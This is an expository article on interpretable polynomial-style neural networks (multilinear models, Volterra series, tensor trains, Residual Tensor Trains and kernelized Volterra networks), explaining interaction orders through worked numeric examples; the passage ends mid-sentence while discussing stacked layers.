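# Interpretable neural networks built from explicit feature-interaction orders

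## Feature interactions, their order, and models written as sums of products

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers, which training sets, usually through many small changes, so that the outputs fit a set of examples. Most trained networks are long compositions of simple steps, and nobody can tell how the inputs combine just by looking at them. A smaller family of networks computes a sum of products of the inputs, where each product has its own coefficient. This family includes tensor-train models, which store their coefficients in a chain of small matrices, and Volterra networks, which grew out of signal processing. One can group the terms of the sum by how many inputs each multiplies, to see how much of a prediction comes from single inputs, how much from pairs, and so on. Determining whether this breakdown explains the model is harder than it looks.

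A feature is one input variable, such as the brightness of a pixel, the age of a patient, or the presence of a word. *Residual Tensor Train* (Chen, Pan and Dong, 2021) says that features interact when the effect of one on the outcome depends on the state of the others. *Exponential Machines* (Novikov, Trofimov and Oseledets, 2016) illustrates this with the reviews "I liked it", "I did not like it", and "I'm not sure". Neither "like" nor "not" determines a review's tone by itself, but together they strongly suggest a complaint.

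The order of an interaction is the number of distinct features in the product. *Interaction Decompositions for Tensor Network Regression* (Convy and Whaley, 2022) calls this the interaction degree. Polynomial degree also counts repeats, so x₁²x₂ has degree three but order two. A formula is multilinear if it is linear in each feature when the others are fixed. No feature repeats within a product in a multilinear formula, so order and degree are equal. A tensor is an array of numbers with any number of indices, such as a vector, which has one, or a matrix, which has two.

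### Three features, eight coefficients

The full multilinear model of three features, which Novikov and colleagues use to introduce their method, has one term for every subset of the features:

f(x) = w₀₀₀ + w₁₀₀x₁ + w₀₁₀x₂ + w₀₀₁x₃ + w₁₁₀x₁x₂ + w₁₀₁x₁x₃ + w₀₁₁x₂x₃ + w₁₁₁x₁x₂x₃

Each digit in a coefficient's subscript shows whether the corresponding feature is in the product (1) or not (0). For example, w₁₀₁ is the coefficient of x₁x₃, and w₀₀₀ is the constant term. The eight coefficients form a 2×2×2 tensor because each of the three indices takes two values.

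Now put numbers in. Let x₁, x₂ and x₃ equal 1 if a review contains "like", "not" and "really" respectively, and 0 if it doesn't, and let a positive output mean a favourable review. Suppose (the values are invented) that the constant is 0.1. The single words get 2.0 for "like", −0.5 for "not" and 0.2 for "really". The pairs get −3.0 for "like" with "not", 1.0 for "like" with "really", and −0.3 for "not" with "really". The triple gets 0.2. In the review "I did not really like it" all three features equal 1, so every product equals 1 as well, and the prediction builds up like this:

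- Order 0: 0.1
- Order 1: 2.0 − 0.5 + 0.2 = 1.7
- Order 2: −3.0 + 1.0 − 0.3 = −2.3
- Order 3: 0.2

The total is −0.3, which is mildly unfavourable. Each of the four lines is an order contribution, the part of the output that comes from all terms of one order. The single words suggest a happy customer, but the pairs reverse that.

The same coefficients also show how the effect of adding the word "like" to a review depends on the other two words. Adding it changes the output by w₁₀₀ + w₁₁₀x₂ + w₁₀₁x₃ + w₁₁₁x₂x₃, which is +2.0 when neither of the other words is present and 2.0 − 3.0 = −1.0 when only "not" is present.

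The contribution of each order depends on the input as well as the coefficients. Suppose each feature were a speech recogniser's confidence that it had heard a word, and all three were 0.5 instead of 1. Halving every feature halves the order-one part, quarters the order-two part and divides the order-three part by eight. The contributions of orders zero to three become 0.1, 0.85, −0.575 and 0.025, for a total of +0.4. With the same coefficients, the pairs no longer outweigh the single words, and the model's prediction is reversed.

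### Why a ReLU network has no such list

An ordinary network instead gets its nonlinearity from an activation function, which it applies to one number at a time between linear steps. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z).

Even one ReLU cannot be written as a finite sum of products of features, because such a sum is a polynomial. A polynomial in one variable that equals zero at infinitely many points is zero everywhere, but ReLU is zero for all negative inputs and then rises. The argument extends to whole networks. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) proves that ReLU networks compute exactly the continuous piecewise linear functions. Such a function divides the input space into regions, and inside each region the output is a constant plus a weighted sum of the features.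 A polynomial that matched the network everywhere would equal one of these linear formulas on a whole region, and two polynomials that agree on a whole region agree everywhere. So a ReLU network is a polynomial only if it reduces to a single linear formula, which contains no interactions.

Where do the interactions go, then? Consider XOR, the function that equals 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, which *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2020) also takes as its worked example. A network with two ReLUs computes it:

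ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 2·ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

The sum of products x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ gives the same outputs as the network on the four inputs made of zeros and ones, but the two differ between those inputs. At x₁ = x₂ = 0.5, the network outputs 1 and the sum of products outputs 0.5. The network's output is 0 where x₁ + x₂ is negative, x₁ + x₂ where that sum is between 0 and 1, and 2 − x₁ − x₂ where it is greater than 1. None of these expressions contains a product, but the features still interact, because raising x₁ increases the output in the middle region and decreases it in the last, and x₂ helps determine which region applies. The interaction comes from the boundaries between regions, so no coefficient measures it.

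Listing the regions instead can be difficult because their number may grow exponentially with the depth of the network, as the survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) notes. *Locally Linear Attributes* calls a full enumeration "wildly impractical".

When every feature is either 0 or 1, any function of d features, including a ReLU network, matches exactly one multilinear polynomial on those inputs, because 2^d coefficients are just enough to fit the 2^d possible inputs. The polynomial's terms list the feature interactions, but those terms aren't visible in the network's weights. The direct way to recover them is to run the network on all 2^d inputs.

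Roheda and Krim (2020), in *Conquering the CNN Over-Parameterization Dilemma*, argue that the necessary degree of nonlinearity is hard to work out in large video-recognition networks. Yun, Krim and Bao (2026), in *Learning with Volterra Neural Networks*, observe that ordinary layers capture higher-order interactions only implicitly, through depth. Both papers promote Volterra networks as an alternative, which gives them a motive to stress these limitations, but the mathematics supports them on this narrow point.

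### The Volterra series

The oldest model with an explicit list of interactions is the Volterra series. *A Unifying View of Wiener and Volterra Theory and Polynomial Kernel Regression* (Franz and Schölkopf, 2006) traces the first systematic description of nonlinear systems to an 1887 publication by Vito Volterra, who was studying functions whose input is also a function, such as a signal that varies over time. The output of a linear system at any moment is a weighted sum of past inputs. Volterra added a weighted sum of products of two past inputs, then of three, and so on. Franz and Schölkopf describe the result as a "Taylor series with memory". A Taylor series expands a function in powers of its present input, and the Volterra series also includes earlier inputs. Norbert Wiener brought the method to engineering in a wartime report of 1942, where he used it to analyse radar noise in a nonlinear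 receiver. It came into general use in the late 1950s.

For a finite list of d inputs (past samples of a signal, or the pixels of an image patch) the integrals become sums. Cutting the series off after products of p factors gives the truncated Volterra series:

f(x) = h₀ + Σᵢ h₁(i) xᵢ + Σᵢ,ⱼ h₂(i, j) xᵢxⱼ + Σᵢ,ⱼ,ₖ h₃(i, j, k) xᵢxⱼxₖ + … + (products of p factors)

Each index runs from 1 to d. The coefficients h₁ form a vector, h₂ a matrix, h₃ a tensor with three indices, and so on. Engineers call these arrays Volterra kernels.

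A Volterra model looks like the three-feature model with more terms, but its indices can repeat, so the quadratic part includes x₁² and the cubic part includes x₁²x₂. With three features, the cubic part has ten distinct products: three cubes, six of the form x₁²x₂, and x₁x₂x₃. The Volterra literature calls all ten "third-order", although only x₁x₂x₃ involves three distinct features. A large cubic part is therefore not by itself evidence that three features act together, since it could come entirely from one feature with a curved effect.

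A Volterra series can approximate any continuous function to any accuracy, as long as the inputs stay within a closed and bounded set. Franz and Schölkopf derive this from the Stone–Weierstrass theorem, a standard result on polynomial approximation. The theorem covers ReLU networks too, but it doesn't indicate how many terms a good approximation needs. Telgarsky (2017), in *Neural networks and rational functions*, proves that a polynomial needs a degree that grows like a power of 1/ε to come within ε of even a single ReLU. Ratios of polynomials need a degree that grows only like a power of the logarithm of 1/ε, even for a whole network. A trained ReLU network can therefore be translated into a truncated Volterra series in principle, but the series may be far too long to use, which makes it appealing to build the network as a sum of products from the start.

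### How fast the list grows

Even models designed as polynomials can have too many terms to compute with easily. The full multilinear model of d features has one coefficient for each subset of the features, which makes 2^d coefficients. The number of products of order j is the number of ways to choose j features out of d. Convy and Whaley shrank their test images from 28×28 pixels to 8×8, or 64 features, partly to keep the calculation manageable. The table compares the toy model with both image sizes.

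| Order | 3 features | 64 features (8×8 image) | 784 features (28×28 image) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 64 | 784 |
| 2 | 3 | 2,016 | 306,936 |
| 3 | 1 | 41,664 | 80,007,984 |
| 4 | none | 635,376 | about 15.6 billion |
| All orders, with the constant | 8 | about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | about 10²³⁶ |

For 64 features, the number of products at each order increases up to order 32, which alone has about 1.8 × 10¹⁸. Volterra models avoid some of this growth by stopping at a low order, but they also allow repeated factors, which add terms. In Franz and Schölkopf's example, the tensor for the fifth-order part on 256 inputs has roughly 10¹² entries. Many of those are duplicates, since x₁x₂ and x₂x₁ are the same product, and about 10¹⁰ distinct coefficients remain.

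No computer can store 10²³⁶ numbers, so a practical model has to generate its coefficients from a much smaller set of trained parameters. Novikov and colleagues used the tensor-train format to fit tensors with 2¹⁶⁰ entries this way. The output is still exactly a sum of products, although nobody writes the sum out.

### What "transparent" can mean

In *Efficient Approximation of Volterra Series for High-Dimensional Systems*, Khoshnan, Petritsch and Bagley (2025) credit the Volterra series with "greater interpretability compared to black-box methods". Such claims are common, and they conflate at least three things a person might know about a model.

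A model's design determines which interaction orders it can contain, before any training. A multilinear model that stops at order two cannot represent a three-way product, whatever the data. Convy and Whaley build tensor networks in which the designer picks the permitted orders, such as only those up to four, and every other product has a coefficient of exactly zero. This guarantee is easy to check, but it excludes nothing in the full model, which permits every order.

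Another is how much each order contributes. Here one needs the trained model and some inputs to run it on. With eight coefficients it takes a minute of arithmetic. With 64 features the ordinary calculation mixes the orders together at every step and a product-by-product evaluation is hopeless, so Convy and Whaley devised a procedure that keeps the orders apart as it goes. A good case for wanting this knowledge comes from Franz and Schölkopf, in *Implicit Wiener Series for Higher-Order Image Analysis*, who predicted the grey value of each pixel from its neighbours in a 5×5 patch. On an artificial image made of lines at various angles, the linear model had a mean squared error of 583.7. Adding the second-order part brought it down to 0.006. That fits the geometry, since it takes two other points to tell which way a line runs. (They first had to adjust the orders so that they did not overlap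 statistically.)

But the size of an order's contribution is a poor guide to its importance. In the review example, contributions of 1.7 and −2.3 mostly cancel, so each is several times larger than the output of −0.3 it is supposed to explain. Convy and Whaley also warn that several orders that look negligible individually may matter together. Recoding the features, for instance from 0/1 to −1/+1, also changes how the output is split among the orders, even when every prediction stays the same.

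The most demanding kind of knowledge is which individual products matter and why, and this is probably what most people want when they ask for an interpretable model. A sum-of-products model has a coefficient for "like" with "not", and in the toy example a reader can see why it should be negative. In a tensor network, though, each coefficient is, in Convy and Whaley's words, "a complicated function of all of the parameters". Any particular coefficient can be computed, but there are 635,376 quadruples of pixels, and a reader who saw the coefficient for pixels 9, 22, 40 and 57 still wouldn't know why it had that value.

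Knowing the contribution of each order does not supply this knowledge, as a small change to the toy model shows. Swapping two of the pair coefficients gives "like" with "not" a coefficient of 1.0 and "like" with "really" a coefficient of −3.0. The order contributions for "I did not really like it" stay at 0.1, 1.7, −2.3 and 0.2. But the score for "I really like it" falls from 3.3 to −0.7, and the score for "I did not like it" rises from −1.4 to 2.6.

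## How a tensor train holds every interaction term

Novikov and colleagues fitted a model of 160 features whose tensor has 2¹⁶⁰ coefficients, and stored the tensor as about 5,000 numbers. Their method, Exponential Machines, keeps a pair of small matrices for each feature. Multiplying 160 of these matrices gives a particular coefficient, but the model makes predictions without computing any coefficient individually.

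### Exponential Machines

The construction first replaces each feature x with the pair [1, x]. Multiplying one entry from each pair gives the product of some subset of the features, because choosing x includes that feature and choosing 1 leaves it out. With three features, there are eight ways to choose, which give the eight products of the three-feature model.

A tensor train then gives feature k two matrices, G_k[0] and G_k[1], which together make up the feature's core. The coefficient of a product of features is a product of matrices, with G_k[1] for each feature that is in the product and G_k[0] for each feature that isn't:

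w(i₁, i₂, …, i_d) = G₁[i₁] G₂[i₂] ⋯ G_d[i_d]

The matrices for the first feature are rows of r numbers, those for the last feature are columns of r numbers, and all the others are r×r, so their product is a single number. The size r is called the bond dimension. Physicists call the same format a matrix product state.

The review model of the previous section, with "like", "not" and "really" as its features, fits into a train of bond dimension 2. A semicolon separates the rows of a matrix:

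- G₁[0] = [1 0] and G₁[1] = [0 1]
- G₂[0] = [0.1 0.2; 2.0 1.0] and G₂[1] = [−0.5 −0.3; −3.0 0.2]
- G₃[0] = [1; 0] and G₃[1] = [0; 1]

The coefficient of "like" with "not" is the product G₁[1] G₂[1] G₃[0]. The row G₁[1] = [0 1] selects the bottom row of G₂[1], which is [−3.0 0.2], and the column G₃[0] = [1; 0] selects that row's first entry, −3.0.

Here the train uses 16 numbers to store eight coefficients, but it saves space when there are more features. At bond dimension 2, ten features need 72 numbers instead of 1,024, and twenty need 152 instead of about a million.

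The prediction is a sum over all 2^d subsets, but nobody has to add them up one by one. Each x_k appears only next to its own core, so the sum factorises in the same way that ac + ad + bc + bd equals (a + b)(c + d). With

A_k = G_k[0] + x_k G_k[1]

the prediction is simply A₁A₂⋯A_d. Multiplying out the brackets would produce every interaction term with its coefficient. For "I did not really like it", where all three features equal 1, A₁ is [1 1], A₂ is [−0.4 −0.1; −1.0 1.2] and A₃ is [1; 1]. Working from the left, A₁A₂ is [−1.4 1.1], and multiplying by A₃ gives −0.3, the same score as before.

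Each step multiplies a row of r numbers by an r×r matrix, which takes r² multiplications, so the number of multiplications per prediction grows as r²d. With 160 features and a bond dimension of 4, that is about 2,500 multiplications, and building the matrices A_k takes about as many again.

The bond dimension limits which sets of coefficients the train can produce. Stoudenmire and Schwab (2016), who proposed a similar classifier at the same time as Novikov and colleagues, note in *Supervised Learning With Quantum-Inspired Tensor Networks* that a train can represent any tensor if its bond dimension is large enough. In the worst case, d features require a bond dimension of 2 to the power d/2, which is over four billion for 64 features. Convy and Whaley put the usual range at 10 to 100 for tensor rings, which are trains with their ends joined. So any practical model of this kind can represent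 only a small part of the space of possible coefficients.

### A linear model in two-by-two matrices

Novikov and colleagues prove that a bond dimension of 2 is enough for any linear model b + w₁x₁ + … + w_dx_d, however many features it has. In their construction, every core between the ends has G_k[0] equal to the identity matrix and G_k[1] equal to [0 w_k; 0 0]. The matrices that produce the prediction are then:

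- A₁ = [1 w₁x₁]
- A_k = [1 w_kx_k; 0 1] for the features in between
- A_d = [b + w_dx_d; 1]

After k features, the running row is [1, w₁x₁ + … + w_kx_k], with the sum so far in its second entry. The last column completes the sum by adding w_dx_d and b. No product of two features can appear, because multiplying [0 w_j; 0 0] by [0 w_k; 0 0] gives a matrix of zeros.

The position in the row therefore shows how many features a term contains, with terms of order zero in the first entry and terms of order one in the second. The construction extends to pairs with a third entry and the matrix [1 u_kx_k 0; 0 1 v_kx_k; 0 0 1]. The third entry accumulates u_jv_kx_jx_k for every pair in which feature j comes before feature k. For 100 features, this gives 4,950 pair coefficients from 198 numbers, but the coefficients can't all be chosen independently, since changing u₁ changes 99 of them.

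Novikov and colleagues found that training from random starting values could stall completely, so they first fitted a linear model and used the linear construction to turn it into a starting tensor train. They also modified gradient descent, the usual method of training by many small corrections. Applying a correction directly to the tensor of coefficients increases its bond dimension, which would soon make the train too big to use. They therefore projected each correction onto the directions that keep the bond dimension fixed, took a step, and then rounded the result to a nearby train of the original size.

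### Trains without the constant

The 1 in [1, x] is essential because without it, each A_k would be x_kG_k[1], and the whole model would reduce to a constant times x₁x₂⋯x_d.

Chen and colleagues object that plain tensor trains have no lower-order terms. In their setup, each position takes in a vector of features, and the output is a sum of products with one entry from every vector. With N positions, every term therefore has N factors. They include Exponential Machines among the models limited in this way, which is misleading. Every term of an Exponential Machine has d factors, but many of them can be the constant 1, so the model includes lower-order terms too.

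Their own solution, the Residual Tensor Train, borrows the skip connection from image-recognition networks. A skip connection is a path that passes a value around a processing step unchanged. For features that are single numbers, let yₙ be the list of r numbers that the model has computed after position n. The recurrence is:

y₁ = x₁u₁

yₙ = yₙ₋₁ + xₙWₙyₙ₋₁ + xₙuₙ

Training sets the r×r matrices Wₙ and the vectors uₙ. The skip connection yₙ₋₁ keeps the earlier products unchanged, xₙWₙyₙ₋₁ adds a copy of each with xₙ multiplied in, and xₙuₙ starts a new product from xₙ alone. By the last position, every subset of the features has appeared except the empty one, so the model has no constant term. At that position, the skip connection passes through a trained matrix that converts the r numbers into as many outputs as the task needs.

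*Residual Matrix Product State for Machine Learning* (Meng, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) had already presented a simpler recurrence without the uₙ. It starts from a list of ones, which supplies the constant, and each step computes (I + xₙWₙ)hₙ₋₁, where I is the identity matrix. The matrix I + xₙWₙ has the same form as G_k[0] + x_kG_k[1] with G_k[0] fixed at the identity, so a skip connection is another way of writing the constant 1 in [1, x]. Fixing half of each core halves the number of trained parameters, and Meng and colleagues report that doing so made almost no difference to accuracy on images of clothing.

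The recurrence of Chen and colleagues fits the same pattern if we put a constant 1 in front of the running list. The row [1 yₙ] then equals [1 yₙ₋₁] times the matrix [1 xₙuₙ; 0 I + xₙWₙ]. So a Residual Tensor Train is an Exponential Machine of bond dimension r + 1, with half of every core fixed. If r is 1 and every Wₙ is zero, the matrices are the ones Novikov and colleagues use for a linear model.

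Chen and colleagues derive two familiar models by deleting parts of the recurrence. Removing the multiplication leaves yₙ = yₙ₋₁ + xₙuₙ, which adds up to an ordinary linear layer. Removing the skip connections instead leaves yₙ = xₙWₙyₙ₋₁ + xₙuₙ, which they identify with the Volterra series.

The second claim holds if every position receives the same vector containing all the inputs, but not if each position receives a different feature. With separate features, the recurrence without skips produces only products of consecutive features ending with the last one, where the shortest is the last feature alone. For three single-number features, these are x₃, x₂x₃ and x₁x₂x₃, whereas a third-order Volterra series in three inputs has 19 products besides the constant. If every position receives all the inputs, the last position produces the linear part, the last two together produce every product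 of two inputs, and so on, although the bond dimension still restricts the coefficients. But the same feature can then enter at several positions, so the number of positions in a term is its polynomial degree and no longer its interaction order.

### Seven coefficients from five weights

Chen and colleagues illustrate their model with three inputs and r = 1, so that everything in the recurrence is a single number. Writing m₂ and m₃ for the multiplying weights W₂ and W₃, the output is:

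y₃ = u₁x₁ + u₂x₂ + u₃x₃ + u₁m₂x₁x₂ + u₁m₃x₁x₃ + u₂m₃x₂x₃ + u₁m₂m₃x₁x₂x₃

There are seven coefficients but only five weights, so the coefficients have to satisfy two equations. If c₁₂ is the coefficient of x₁x₂ and so on, then c₁₂c₁₃ = c₁c₁₂₃ and c₁c₂₃ = c₂c₁₃, whatever the training data.

To fit the review example, this model needs u₁, u₂ and u₃ to be 2.0, −0.5 and 0.2, which match the single-word coefficients. It also needs m₂ to be −1.5 to get −3.0 for "like" with "not", and m₃ to be 0.5 to get 1.0 for "like" with "really". All five weights are now fixed, and they determine the other two coefficients.

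| Product | Coefficient in the review model | Coefficient in the five-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| like | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| not | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| really | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| like × not | −3.0 | −3.0 |
| like × really | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| not × really | −0.3 | −0.25 |
| like × not × really | 0.2 | −1.5 |

The coefficient for "not" with "really" happens to be close, but the triple's coefficient is far off. Without the constant, "I did not really like it" scores −2.05 instead of −0.4. Other weights would spread the error differently, but none would remove it.

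The restriction comes from the recurrence, whose last step is y₃ = (1 + m₃x₃)y₂ + u₃x₃. When "really" is present, this step multiplies y₂, the result from the earlier words, by 1.5, whether those words amount to praise or complaint. The model applies this rule to whichever feature comes last, which might be reasonable for an adverb but makes no sense for some other features.

The sequence of the features therefore matters, although a sum of products has no natural sequence. If "really" came first, the two equations would link different coefficients. The same problem arises with images, because a chain cannot keep every pixel next to all its neighbours. Stoudenmire and Schwab used a zigzag path that keeps neighbouring pixels fairly close on average.

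A larger bond dimension loosens these restrictions but doesn't remove them. If we cut a tensor train between two features, we can arrange all its coefficients in a table, with one row for each subset of the features to the left of the cut and one column for each subset to the right. The number of linearly independent rows, called the table's rank, cannot exceed the bond dimension r. For 64 features cut in the middle, the table has about four billion rows, and at a bond dimension of 20 every row is a weighted sum of the same 20 rows. *Algebraic Geometry of Matrix Product States* (Critch and Morton, 2014) studies the case in which every position has the same core, and uses polynomial equations to characterise the tensors that can be represented, much as the two equations above restrict the three-feature model.

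This coupling makes coefficients harder to interpret. The −1.5 in the table is a side effect of fitting two pairs of words, not a sign that the triple meant anything in the data. Convy and Whaley suggest that the coupling may also affect trained networks, forcing a model to accept poor low-order coefficients to avoid harmful high-order terms.

Some designs separate the orders more fully. *tensorFM* (Mazzetto, Khalili and colleagues, 2026) uses categories such as country and hour of the day to predict outcomes such as whether someone will click on an advertisement. It has a separate tensor of interaction strengths for each order from two upwards, so a designer can remove the third-order part by setting its tensor to zero without changing anything else. The separation is incomplete because each category value has a vector of trained numbers, and all the interaction tensors use these same vectors.

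### Deleting a connection

Chen and colleagues describe their model as flexible because a designer can add or remove interaction terms by adding or removing connections. In their three-input example, they delete the skip connection that carries y₁ past the second position and report that the x₁x₃ term disappears while the other six remain.

The recurrence gives a different result. Without that skip connection, y₂ = m₂x₂y₁ + u₂x₂, and the output becomes:

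y₃ = u₂x₂ + u₃x₃ + u₁m₂x₁x₂ + u₂m₃x₂x₃ + u₁m₂m₃x₁x₂x₃

The x₁x₃ term is gone, but so is the x₁ term, which the printed formula keeps. Both terms contain x₁ and omit x₂, so both required the skip past x₂. With the weights from the table, a review containing "like" but neither of the other words would now score 0 instead of 2.0.

To remove x₁x₃ alone, the designer must first split the connection in two. One branch takes y₁ straight to the output and the other takes it to the multiplication by x₃, and the designer cuts only the second. The last step then becomes y₃ = y₂ + m₃x₃(y₂ − y₁) + u₃x₃, where y₂ is the original value with its skip connection intact. This produces the six terms that Chen and colleagues list.

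In a longer chain, cutting the skip at position n removes every product that includes an earlier feature but not xₙ. Each connection therefore controls a group of terms, and these groups don't correspond to interaction orders. In the example, the cut removed one term of order one and one of order two.

### How the feature map changes what order means

A feature map converts a feature into the vector a tensor train receives. So far the vector has been [1, x], or just x with skip connections. For their image tests, Chen and colleagues used a different map, which Stoudenmire and Schwab had taken from quantum physics. It converts a pixel value x between 0 and 1 into [cos(πx/2), sin(πx/2)].

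In a Residual Tensor Train with this map, the order-one term for a pixel is a·cos(πx/2) + b·sin(πx/2), which is a curve. The power series of sin(πx/2) contains x, x³, x⁵ and so on. Because each pixel has its own position, a term's order is still the number of pixels it multiplies together, regardless of the powers of their values.

Even that count can overstate how much pixels interact. The product cos(πx₁/2)·sin(πx₂/2) has order two, but the cosine equals 1 when x₁ is 0. Pixels near the edge of a handwritten-digit image are almost always blank, with a value of 0. If pixel 1 is one of them, the product reduces to sin(πx₂/2), a function of pixel 2 alone, on nearly every image.

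The difficulty is worse in a plain train without skip connections, because neither the cosine nor the sine is constant. As Stoudenmire and Schwab point out, if every other pixel stays fixed, the output is a·cos(πx/2) + b·sin(πx/2), where x is the remaining pixel's value. The output is independent of that pixel only if this expression is constant. Setting a = b gives the same output at x = 0 and x = 1, which is enough if all the images are pure black and white. But for a grey pixel with x = 0.5, the output is 1.41 times as large. On greyscale images, every nonzero output therefore depends on every pixel, and there are no lower orders to measure.

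Efthymiou, Hidary and Leichenauer (2019), in *TensorNetwork for Machine Learning*, describe both this map and a linear one, [1 − p, p], where p is the pixel value. They use the linear map and say that the choice is not very important. It may not matter for accuracy, but it does for interpreting the coefficients. Since 1 − p and p add up to 1, the linear map allows the same functions as [1, p], but its coefficients mean something different. For example, the function p₁ becomes p₁(1 − p₂) + p₁p₂, so a function of one pixel turns into two terms with two factors each. Counting factors would give the wrong order, so one has to convert back to [1, p] first.

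Novikov and colleagues also show how to extend the feature map. Mapping each feature x to [1, x, log x] gives each core three matrices instead of two and adds terms such as x₁·log(x₂) to the model. A term's order is still the number of distinct features in it, because a term can contain x₁ or log(x₁) but not both.

They treat categories similarly. The usual method turns a category with K possible values into K separate 0/1 features, so the model includes terms for combinations that cannot occur, such as a car that is both red and blue. Giving the whole category one core with K + 1 matrices avoids these terms and reduces the number of parameters from 2Kr² to (K + 1)r². The category then counts as one feature instead of K.

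A more recent option is to learn the map. *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* (2025) passes each feature through its own small neural network and appends a constant 1, which gives [ψ(x), 1]. Here ψ(0) = 0, and ψ can have up to eight components. The constant keeps the orders separate, and each term is a product of learned curves in distinct features. A reader would then need the shapes of two curves as well as a coefficient to understand an order-two term.

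### Starting values and stability

A tensor train multiplies together one matrix per feature, so it is sensitive to the size of the matrices' initial entries. Chen and colleagues analyse this by drawing all the initial weights at random with mean zero and variance σ²/r. They define s as σ² times the expected sum of squares of the vector entering a position. In a plain train, each position multiplies the variance of the running values by s.

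Their images have 196 pixels, so the effect compounds 195 times after the first position. If s is 1.1, the variance grows by a factor of about a hundred million, and if s is 0.9, it falls to about a billionth. The corrections used in training grow or shrink in the same way. A plain train therefore needs s to be almost exactly 1, and s depends on the data as well as the weights. The [cos, sin] map helps because the squares of its two values always add up to 1, so setting σ² = 1 gives s = 1.

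With skip connections, the variance q changes from one position to the next according to

qₙ = (1 + s)qₙ₋₁ + s

Since 1 + s is always greater than 1, the values cannot vanish, but they can still explode. To prevent this, Chen and colleagues state that s must be much less than 1, which is easier to satisfy because it only sets an upper limit. How small s must be depends on the length of the chain. Over 196 pixels, s = 0.01 gives roughly sevenfold growth, but s = 0.1 gives the same hundred-million-fold growth as s = 1.1 in the plain train. Meng and colleagues saw this in practice when they used initial weights with a standard deviation of around 0.1. Training became unstable and accuracy stayed near 10%, the same as guessing among ten classes.

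The condition also affects which orders dominate at the start. The recurrence makes the final variance proportional to (1 + s)^N − 1 for N features. In the expansion, the term for each order k is s^k times the number of products of that order. For 196 pixels and s = 0.01, orders one and two each account for about a third of the initial variance, and order three for a fifth. At s = 0.1, the variance centres on order 18. Meng and colleagues expect contributions to decay exponentially with order when the weights are small. But the number of products also grows with order, so the decay starts at order one only if s is below about 2/N.

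Using random values in both halves of every core makes the model start at a much higher interaction order. If features are −1 or +1 and G_k[0] and G_k[1] have equal variances, the term for every subset of features starts with the same variance, so the initial variance of a 30-feature model is centred on order 15. This supports one of the two explanations Novikov and colleagues offer for their stalled training, that random starting values let high-order terms dominate. Their other explanation is the compounding that Chen and colleagues later analysed.

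## Volterra networks and what happens when their layers are stacked

Volterra networks limit each layer to products of two or three inputs and stack layers to get longer products, whereas a tensor train with one core per feature can multiply all its features together. Roheda and Krim designed Volterra networks to recognise actions in video with fewer parameters than an ordinary network needs.

### Convolutions that multiply pixels

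An ordinary image network consists mostly of convolutions, which compute a weighted sum of the values in each small patch, using the same weights for every patch. An activation function then makes the result nonlinear. Roheda and Krim remove the activation function and instead add a weighted sum of products of two values from the patch. In video, a patch spans several frames, so a product can multiply a pixel by its neighbour or by the same pixel one frame later.

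A filter on a patch of d values needs d weights for the linear part and d^r for products of r values. A patch of 3×3 pixels over two frames has 18 values, so it needs 324 weights for products of two, 5,832 for products of three and 104,976 for products of four. A layer needs a set of these weights for each pair of input and output channels. Roheda and Krim therefore stop at products of two and feed the results into another filter of the same kind. Eight such filters in a row need only 2,736 weights per pair of channels.

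They also tried compressing the 18×18 matrix of pair weights into a sum of Q simpler matrices, each the product of a column and a row of 18 numbers. With Q = 7, this reduces 324 weights to 252. In their main test, described below, the compression lowered accuracy from 90.28% to 86.16%.

### A branch for each power

The kernelized Volterra Neural Network, or kVNN, avoids the large arrays altogether. Yun, Krim and Bao (2026), in *kVNN*, compute the output of each filter as

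f(x) = Σᵣ Σᵢ γᵣ,ᵢ (x·wᵣ,ᵢ)ʳ

Here x·w is a weighted sum of the values in the patch, r is the power, and i counts the terms with that power, which they call atoms. Training sets the weights w and the multipliers γ. The atoms with the same power form a branch, so the linear, quadratic and cubic parts of a filter have no parameters in common. (The "kernels" in the name are the functions (x·w)ʳ, not the coefficient arrays that engineers call Volterra kernels.)

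An atom of any power needs d + 1 numbers. For the 18-value patch, a cubic atom needs 19 numbers, while the full cubic array needs 5,832.

As with tensor trains, the saving comes from restricting the coefficients. A single quadratic atom gives the product xᵢxⱼ the coefficient 2γwᵢwⱼ and the squares xᵢ² and xⱼ² the coefficients γwᵢ² and γwⱼ², so it can't contain x₁x₂ without also containing x₁² and x₂². Getting x₁x₂ alone takes two atoms, since x₁x₂ = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)², and getting x₁x₂x₃ alone takes four cubic atoms. Yun and colleagues use one quadratic atom per filter for images and four for video. In their image networks, a filter that adds an interaction between two inputs therefore also adds a curved effect of each input, even if the data contain no such effect.

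### Squares and repeated factors

Yun and colleagues call the power r the interaction order, but it is really the polynomial degree. The difference shows up in even the smallest quadratic atom:

(x₁ + 2x₂)² = x₁² + 4x₁x₂ + 4x₂²

When both inputs equal 1, this atom outputs 9. Only 4 of that comes from the interaction, and the other 5 comes from the squares, which involve one feature each. In the cubic branch, the same weighted sum gives

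(x₁ + 2x₂)³ = x₁³ + 6x₁²x₂ + 12x₁x₂² + 8x₂³

This "third-order" atom has no term of order three, because there are only two features to multiply.

Repeats make up a smaller share of the list when there are more inputs. The 18-value patch has 153 products of two different values and only 18 squares. But squares can matter more than their number suggests. If the inputs are independent and have mean zero, every product of two different inputs averages to zero, so the average output of a quadratic atom comes entirely from squares.

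Within one layer, it is easy to separate the interaction orders. Let P₁ be the sum of the weighted inputs wⱼxⱼ, P₂ the sum of their squares and P₃ the sum of their cubes. The atoms then split as follows, before multiplying by γ:

| | Quadratic atom | Cubic atom |
|---|---|---|
| Order 1 | P₂ | P₃ |
| Order 2 | P₁² − P₂ | 3(P₁P₂ − P₃) |
| Order 3 | none | P₁³ − 3P₁P₂ + 2P₃ |

For the cubic example with both inputs equal to 1, P₁, P₂ and P₃ are 3, 5 and 9. The contributions of orders one, two and three are 9, 18 and 0, which sum to 27. A single kVNN layer can therefore be split exactly by interaction order, although its branches don't show this split directly.

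### The degree doubles with every layer

Stacking layers breaks the link between branches and orders. Suppose one filter in the first layer outputs h = x₁ + x₂x₃, and a filter in the next layer computes h + h². The linear branch of the second filter contributes x₁ + x₂x₃, which already includes an interaction. Its quadratic branch contributes

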